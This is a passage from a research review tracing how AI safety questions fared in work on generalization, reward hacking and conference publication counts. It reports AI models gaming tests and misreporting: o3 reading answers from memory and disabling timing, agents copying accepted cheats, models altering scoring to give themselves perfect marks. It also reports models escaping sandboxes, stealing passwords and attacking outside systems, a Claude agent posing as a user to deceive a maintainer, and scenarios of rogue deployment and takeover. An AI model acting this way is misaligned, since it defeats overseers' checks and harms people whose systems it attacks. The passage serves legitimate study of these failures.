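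*WILDS* made the comparison on data from real applications. Tumour-detection software was 93.2% accurate in the hospitals it had learned from but 70.3% accurate in a new one. A toxic-comment filter was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on the demographic group it handled worst. IRM raised the accuracy for that group to 66.3%. On the other eight datasets where Koh and colleagues tried IRM, it did worse than ordinary training. On one of them, a set of cell images, it scored 8.2% and ordinary training scored 29.9%.

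### What this programme was for

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to stop networks from absorbing biases and accidental correlations, and thought the idea might also help with fairness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention transport, security and healthcare, and hope for "fairer, safer, and more reliable" systems. Koh and colleagues want models that people can deploy reliably. There is no reason to doubt that these researchers wanted to prevent harm, but they were concerned with software that makes mistakes, and they did not take their aims from the alignment literature. Their research programme therefore did not start with a question about systems' goals that it could later lose.

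Its measurements fit those purposes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called for models that perform well on unfamiliar data and detect when they are performing badly. The main results of all three projects cover only performance. DomainBed reports average accuracy, while *WILDS* reports the worst result among known groups for several of its datasets, which is closer to what a safety claim needs. But that measure includes only groups that somebody thought to label.

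Motives are harder to separate than the introductions suggest. Open Philanthropy, which had recommended *Concrete Problems* to its readers, helped fund *WILDS*. Koh and colleagues also thank Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. A funder may have had a safety question in mind that the researchers did not share, or did not think worth mentioning to readers interested in applications such as tumour detection.

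### Researchers who worked on both sides

David Krueger certainly had one in mind. He helped to write the 2018 plan for recursive reward modelling, and in 2020 he and Andrew Critch published a long research agenda on preventing human extinction. In the same year, Krueger and others proposed a rival to IRM in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). The simpler version of their method adds a penalty when a model's errors differ from one source of data to another:

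$$\sum_{e} R_e + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

In the coloured digits example, let $R_e$ be the share of wrong answers in training source $e$. Relying on colour gives errors of 0.20 and 0.10, with a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. Relying on shape gives an error of 0.25 in both sources, with a sum of 0.50 and no variance. When $\beta$ is above 80, the variance penalty for colour exceeds the 0.20 gap between the sums, so training favours shape even though it causes more mistakes on the training data. The idea is that differences between the training sources may indicate larger differences in new conditions.

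The paper's introduction presents changed conditions as an obstacle to the practical use of neural networks and, like Arjovsky and colleagues, uses the example of a cow on a beach. It does not mention extinction. In his profile on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, Krueger writes that the primary goal of his work is "to increase AI existential safety", and lists out-of-distribution generalization and invariant prediction among the relevant topics. He asks how researchers can get systems to generalize in the ways people intend, and expects reward models to need good generalization too. Slides from a Safe and Trusted AI summer school (2023) also cover distributional shift and invariant prediction under the heading of AI safety and alignment.

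Krueger has not said in these places why the 2020 paper leaves out his reason, but he gives an indirect answer in an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. He doubts that anyone can make alignment reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe, so he expects people will sometimes have to agree not to build or deploy a system. That would take broad support among academics, and he does not think "the die hard people" who are already convinced can manage it alone. This explains why he wanted to work among machine learning researchers and be understood by them, but it does not show that he wrote any particular introduction with that in mind.

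The paper gave no safety reason for the method and did not discuss which goal a system learns, so people who picked up the method had no safety motivation to drop. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains the formula and its geometry to engineers. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), which presents a later method that also compares errors across sources, defines its task as performing well on unseen domains. Krueger himself continued to work on the question of which goal a system learns. He joined the team behind the CoinRun experiment after the first version of its paper had appeared, and proposed the calculation that separates goal-directed paths from mechanical ones. The CoinRun paper suggests that methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation might help an agent learn what actually earns its reward.

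Dan Hendrycks has also worked for both audiences. He helped make a set of deliberately corrupted photographs that Koh and colleagues list among the field's common tests, and he wrote a 2021 agenda on machine learning safety, with Steinhardt and others, that Langosco and colleagues cite. He is also known for research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is the half of the *Concrete Problems* request that accuracy tests don't measure. Such a detector would probably not have stopped the CoinRun agent from learning the wrong goal, but it might have warned someone that a coin in the middle of a level was new.

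### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 researchers found a failure of generalization in chatbots that brought the question of which goal a system learned to many more people's attention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the failure in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They gave models such as GPT-4o further training on examples of code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that humans should be enslaved. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

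The most informative part of the experiment is a control that presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. With this framing, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not cause it either. The two sets of insecure examples contain nearly identical code but imply different intentions. The original examples fit "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users" equally well, much as the training levels fitted both "move right" and "get the coin". The models seem to have learned some of the more general lesson, which was to harm users.

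The comparison with CoinRun is imperfect. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a correct reward, whereas these researchers deliberately trained on bad behaviour and were surprised by how far it spread. Most of the tests are also questions and answers, so they show a change in what a model says more clearly than a goal it would pursue over time.

Others have reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares secure and insecure training in four model families, using eight open-ended questions asked 30 times each. It finds that alignment scores fell after insecure training in all four families.

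OpenAI researchers treated the result as a problem of generalization from the start. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training. They compared the models' activations before and after fine-tuning and found features that corresponded to misaligned personas, of which a "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on the misaligned behavior. On this explanation, the model learned during its original training how villains talk, and fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more likely to talk like one.

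*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by intervening. It identifies a small set of activation directions that exist before the harmful training and are common to four unrelated subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misalignment at a rate of 27.7%. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%, and adding them to a model with no harmful training produced rates as high as 45.4%.

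The villainous personas of misaligned models probably come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text connected with persona features and found recurring stories of domination and villainous characters. Further training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Presenting the content as an assistant's reply may therefore matter as much as the content itself.

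The spread of misalignment is also more predictable than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how close a new prompt is to the harmful training examples, using the model's activations from before it was trained on them. In all twelve settings tested, closer prompts drew more evil responses. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted some of the variation between questions from activations recorded before training. Safety researchers are thus predicting misalignment from distance to the training data, which statisticians had already used to predict errors in a new domain.

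A repaired model's behaviour can also depend on how closely the test resembles the original training. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such repairs. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o received 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and then gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time on the usual questions. It still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when the instructions resembled those of a coding task, a problem that a developer testing only ordinary conversation would have missed.

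Ordinary training can also shift a model's behaviour, though less dramatically. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Training the models to imitate worked solutions moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, with improvements about as common as declines. RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, moved them by 1.53. Penalizing divergence from the original model reduced the changes caused by imitation. The RLVR runs also used such a penalty, so the smaller figure may not apply to developers who have removed it.

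### Whether robustness is good in itself

Research on generalization rarely mentions goals. One view is that this hardly matters, because systems that work in more places cause fewer accidents. If software finds a patient's tumour, for example, the patient is better off whatever the developers had in mind. This view seems right for a tumour detector, because it only labels images and has no means of pursuing anything else.

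Langosco and colleagues doubt that it holds for agents. A system that becomes incompetent in new conditions can cause accidents, but one that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal can do much more harm. If the CoinRun agent had lost its competence when the coin moved, it would have fallen into a pit.

Robustness research can still help a system learn the intended goal if it varies the right things. The 100,000 levels already differed in layout and enemies, which taught the agent to survive almost anywhere but not to pursue the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels did more to teach it that goal than all the other variation. But the researchers knew to move the coin because they had designed the test around it.

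## Reward hacking: a safety question that returned through engineering

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In reward hacking, another of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the system exploits a flaw in the reward. For several years, people who trained chatbots mostly treated reward hacking as a question of how far to push the training. A run of embarrassing and sometimes alarming failures in 2025 and 2026 led developers to ask the wider safety question again.

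### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

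Clark and Amodei argued that reward hacking matters because it can lead to "undesired or even dangerous actions" and because it breaks the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. The second reason is enough for someone who only wants a product to work.

The safety worry is that reward hacking gets worse as the optimizer improves. A weak agent may race only because it never finds the lagoon. A stronger one finds it, and an agent that understood computers might change the score in the machine's memory. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) shows how hard it is to rule this out by choosing a better score. It defines two rewards as unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. When an agent can choose among all possible ways of behaving, including partly random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent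 can learn nothing from a constant reward. When the agent has only a finite set of behaviours to choose from, useful unhackable pairs always exist, so limiting what the agent can do helps.

Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as one remedy. RLHF follows that suggestion, but a system can exploit a reward model too.

### How far to trust a reward model

To measure this kind of exploitation directly, researchers would have to collect fresh human judgements at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the people:

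1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers. The team treated its verdicts as the truth.
2. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these verdicts.
3. They optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases, they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from those of the original model:

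$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{new}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of the log-ratio that Ziegler and colleagues had used in their penalty. It is zero when the two models are equally likely to write any given answer. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

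As optimization went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the change in the gold score, each with its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they turn into losses. Take best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, with a gain of $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$, which corresponds to using the proxy to pick from about 150 answers. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, the gain has shrunk to 0.75, and at $d = 4$ it is zero. The team proposed the best-of-$n$ curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

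Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline. A larger language model did not make it worse, which seems to contradict the worry about better optimizers. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance and exploited the proxy by about the same amount. But Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. None of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. The experiment also leaves out human judges' mistakes.

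The paper presents its measurements as a step towards avoiding "dangerous misalignment of future AI systems", so this group was still asking the safety question.

### Over-optimization as a training problem

A developer with no interest in future systems can use the same curves to decide when to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) maximises the proxy's score subject to a limit on the distance, $D_{\text{KL}} \le K$, and examines how large $K$ should be for a given number of human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

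Lambert gives over-optimization a chapter of his textbook and distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model gets higher scores from the reward model, even on new examples, but the reward model was never quite the right measure. Symptoms in early chatbots included stock phrases such as "Certainly!", constant apologies and agreement with whatever the user said. Some models repeated rare tokens that a reward model happened to score highly.

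He considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model, but he describes ways to manage it. Developers can combine several reward models, change the optimizer, or penalise the trained model's distance from the reference model, as most RLHF systems still do in 2026. They also monitor this distance during training, partly because a very large value may indicate a bug.

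Researchers disagree somewhat about what the penalty achieves. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

Lambert's chapter ends with a short section on the misalignment that over-optimization "would enable", with sycophancy as the main example. The chapter does not discuss models that manipulate their scorer on purpose, which Gao and colleagues had warned about. In this literature, the safety question had narrowed to how long a developer can trust an imperfect score when training a present-day chatbot.

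### An update that users liked

The updated GPT-4o that praised a self-described prophet in April 2025 was a damaging example of this narrower problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

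OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. User ratings had been both a training signal and one of the measures in the final trial, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval.

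OpenAI described the result as a safety concern, because the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and people were now asking it for deeply personal advice. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised that deception, unreliability and personality faults could now block a release too. The incident was also a bug, and the developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that it covered "an AI personality bug".

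### Models that know they are cheating

The boat had no concept of a race, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that language models can no longer be excused by a similar lack of understanding. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. The model wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

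Across one large set of tasks, METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs. On another set, in which the model could read the whole scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common. Instructions made little difference. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints METR's results for one task, based on 20 runs per prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
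|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR called the cheating relatively benign, since the programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more concerned that if cheating earns a higher reward, training may favour models that scheme over models that do what people ask. A developer who penalises every cheat a monitor catches may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then fix the scoring function.

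Whether more capable models cheat more often is still unclear. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long concerned about advanced AI, finds that models' methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. But the three studies that compare how often models cheat disagree. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more often, though each found one model family that was an exception. The third found that more capable models generally cheat less often.

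### What models learn from successful cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Its researchers taught models about three ways to fool programming tests, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests had run. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

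The models and much of the training system in that study are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore repeats the experiments with four open models. In one version, the models learned about the tricks from roughly 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and research papers. A control group went through the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled.

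Two of the four models learned to cheat from the documents. Over two runs each, they gave misaligned responses 5.7% to 12.8% of the time, averaged across six tests. Most of the increase came from one test, "Frame Colleague", where the rates were 15% to 65%. The comparison is uncertain for the smaller model because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents alone had raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues therefore reproduced the effect, but it was weaker and less consistent than Anthropic had reported.

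They also tested the standard remedy for over-optimization, which is to penalise distance from the original model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, which made the cheating harder to notice. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the trick and behaved worse on other tests.

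*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same link between cheating and misalignment in separate experiments. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that such cheating is acceptable, kept misalignment about as low as in models that had never cheated. Anthropic had also found this effective. Nobody fully understands why it works, but one idea is that exploiting a test no longer teaches the model to break rules.

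Anthropic later tried a larger version on purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The team tentatively concluded that reward hacking was a plausible contributor to recent real incidents. According to Rogero, OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests.

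### Cheating that passes between agents

Most of this research examined models working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents in total.

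Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of which teammates' submissions had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. Another is that the record gives working code to an agent that has just failed the test.

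Vaid also reports that cheating emerged spontaneously, with 33% of team agents cheating before they had seen anyone else's work. A follow-up traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, while agents working alone with the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

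Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

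About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, so the contagion does not affect every language model.

### A fault, a warning or both

Some reward hacking is still only a nuisance. In 2026, for example, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often. According to Rogero, OpenAI explained that a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which mentioned the creatures even more.

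Developers' system cards, which report tests of a new model, show both ways of treating the problem. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a note on reward hacking among its evaluations of the model's autonomy, where cheating can distort the measurement of a potentially dangerous ability. *Reward Hacking*, a set of public notes on the card, reports that on coding problems with no honest solution, the model cheated 37.5% of the time under one condition and 20.0% under another, the lowest rates of any model compared. The card also scores the model's conduct as a coding agent on six qualities, including efficiency as well as safety and honesty. According to the notes, a check for deliberate underperformance found two cases in which the model had altered the scoring system to give itself perfect marks.

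Outside evaluators tend to treat reward hacking as a safety question. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This assessment of catastrophic risk also includes rates of cheating on programming tests. Rogero reports that the study found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks.

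Paul Christiano made the connection most directly in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he said he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth as humans do now. He said that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

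Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid, since training rewards models for high scores and they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code online during a safety evaluation, then created a second identity and posed as a user to persuade a human maintainer that the code was reasonable. His three-year estimate is a personal judgement and is not derived from any rate of cheating on tests. But Christiano, who had developed RLHF to expose such problems, was now describing them in systems that companies were already using.

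### Why this question survived, and what it may miss

Reward hacking costs developers money. Customers notice when an agent says it has fixed a program that still fails. Cheating also makes test scores useless for comparing models. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and that the auditing model judged 63% of the successes to have retrieved a known solution. Developers had no comparable commercial reason to use process supervision, because few customers complain when a mathematics model reaches the right number through bad reasoning, and the model still scores a point.

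That pressure works only when someone notices a failure and dislikes it. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it quickly because the flattery was so extreme. A slightly flattering model might have kept its good ratings for much longer. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high reward. They found the problem very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

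Better graders do not help with work that nobody knows how to grade, which was the problem that originally interested Christiano. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

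## Counts of papers, benchmarks and what researchers know

The histories of seven methods can't show how often safety motives disappear across machine learning. For wider evidence, some researchers have counted papers or compared benchmark scores, and others have surveyed the people who do the work.

### Safety papers at ten conferences

In November 2026, Silva and Serena Oduro published a count of safety and ethics papers. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by seven conferences on machine learning and language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers from the safety and ethics classes if safety or ethics was only a minor part of them.

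In 2020 this left 34 safety papers, or 0.5% of all accepted papers. There were 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when safety overtook ethics. The growth went mostly to a few topics:

| Main topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers | Abstracts that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 2% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% | 22% |
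| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 5% |

The top three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the dangers most common in public warnings. Of these, 14 are on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried) and one on biological risk. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers mention no harm.

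The 1.3% is a count of topics and is weak evidence about motives, so it doesn't show that safety researchers have mostly forgotten about catastrophe. Someone who works on debate because they fear superhuman AI would be counted under scalable oversight, and someone who looks for hidden goals inside models would probably be counted under interpretability. The safety total can also overstate how many researchers are motivated by safety. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even when the model is a toy, so a researcher who studies a small network out of curiosity can add to the total. Many people came to interpretability for reasons other than safety.

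The corpus also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports. It omits METR's report on models that cheat, for example. The 1.3% therefore applies only to papers accepted to the main tracks of academic conferences, and the share in the wider field could be considerably higher.

A topic's share of safety papers can also fall while its number of papers grows. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but its count rose from six to about eight because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5% while growing from 19 papers to more than 400.

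### Safety as a main goal or a side note

The second pass comes closest to measuring motivation. The language model scored each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the main goal. Of the 3,172 papers first classed as safety, 990 (31%) scored 1 and were removed.

Silva and Oduro nevertheless write that safety research became "more committed as it grew". Their appendix has no table of yearly figures, but it reports that in every year the share of papers that passed was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share first classed as safety. The totals imply a slightly smaller average gap of 1.4 points. If the gap was 1.4 points every year, about 1.9% of accepted papers were first classed as safety in 2020 and 0.5% passed, so roughly a quarter of the safety papers passed. In 2025 about 7.8% were first classed as safety and 6.4% passed, or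 roughly four-fifths. The claim is therefore consistent with the 31%, which is an average over a period of rapid change.

This is some evidence against the idea that mentioning safety has become mostly decorative. If it had, passing mentions of safety should have grown faster than serious work on it, and they seem to have grown only about as fast as the conferences. But the method can't detect the most complete loss of safety motivation, where a paper uses a safety technique without mentioning safety. Such a paper would most likely go into general machine learning in the first pass and never reach the second. The paper on SimPO, the simplified version of DPO, is probably an example.

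The score is also the least reliable label in the study. Silva and Oduro had a model from another developer repeat the second pass on a sample. After they weighted the sample to match the whole corpus, the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper passed. Most papers pass, though, so two models that guessed would also agree often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

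Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa is 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%, since $(0.85 - 0.72)/(1 - 0.72) \approx 0.46$. The models achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided labels, gives 0.79. One author read the 34 abstracts on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29.

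This uncertainty is much too small to explain a 38-fold rise in the number of papers. The rise in commitment is more doubtful because it depends entirely on the uncertain label.

### Disagreement over what counts as safety

Silva and Oduro do not think the remedy is more research on catastrophe as the field now defines it. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, safety researchers and AI companies make a similar choice when they treat a bioweapon as a catastrophe and harm to Black people as a problem of bias.

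Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules produce part of this pattern by putting most work on social bias in the ethics class, so they also checked the vocabulary of papers regardless of class. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the language of safety. Even researchers who found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English published the result as ethics, although the harm came from the safety measures themselves. Someone who accepts this argument would say that the original safety question was too narrow, and would not judge the field's health by how closely researchers still keep to it.

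Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro, one that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro's corpus contained 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, but the narrower rules put only 27.3% of them in that class and most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning. One count can include research, such as work on out-of-distribution generalization, that the other leaves out, so any statement about the size of the safety field depends heavily on the definition.

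Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. They also classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because those authors' papers contain keywords from both fields. Co-authorship is evidence of social distance, but two people who never write together may still share a motive.

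Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reached a more inclusive conclusion after reviewing 383 papers, which they selected from almost 2,800 candidates found by November 2023. They see AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and they worry that an exclusive focus on extinction drives away people who could help. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addresses. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the work on existential risk, along with theoretical studies of agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their rewards.

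The review also describes a change that counts against a loss of safety motivation. Earlier research on training agents mostly addressed technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, while more recent studies explicitly try to match an agent's reward to human goals. However, the review can't show a loss of motivation, because it included only papers whose authors stated a need for safe AI. If a group adopted a safety method but stopped giving that reason, its papers would be left out.

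Navaie's pilot on research norms has a similar limitation. It also found that nine of the ten alignment papers discussed their limitations substantively, but only one adequately disclosed its methods and data. None of the ten had independent verification, but in a sample this small, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 27.8%. Navaie was also proposing a code of conduct to correct the faults he was looking for. He plans a larger study with a second coder. The pilot includes no mainstream papers for comparison, so it can't show whether safety research is worse than the rest of machine learning.

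### Separating safety scores from general ability

Even when authors say their work is about safety, they may be measuring something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. "Safetywashing" means presenting work or products as safety progress when they are mainly something else. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, led the team, and Dan Hendrycks came up with the idea for the study.

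They first needed one number for each model's general ability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. This stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating.
3. They combined the rescaled scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible.

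If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the result is

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

This single number accounts for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test results. Llama-3 70B, a large model, scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The team then checked whether a safety benchmark puts the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

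$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both measures, except that the top two swap places. Then $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. A completely reversed order gives −1. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

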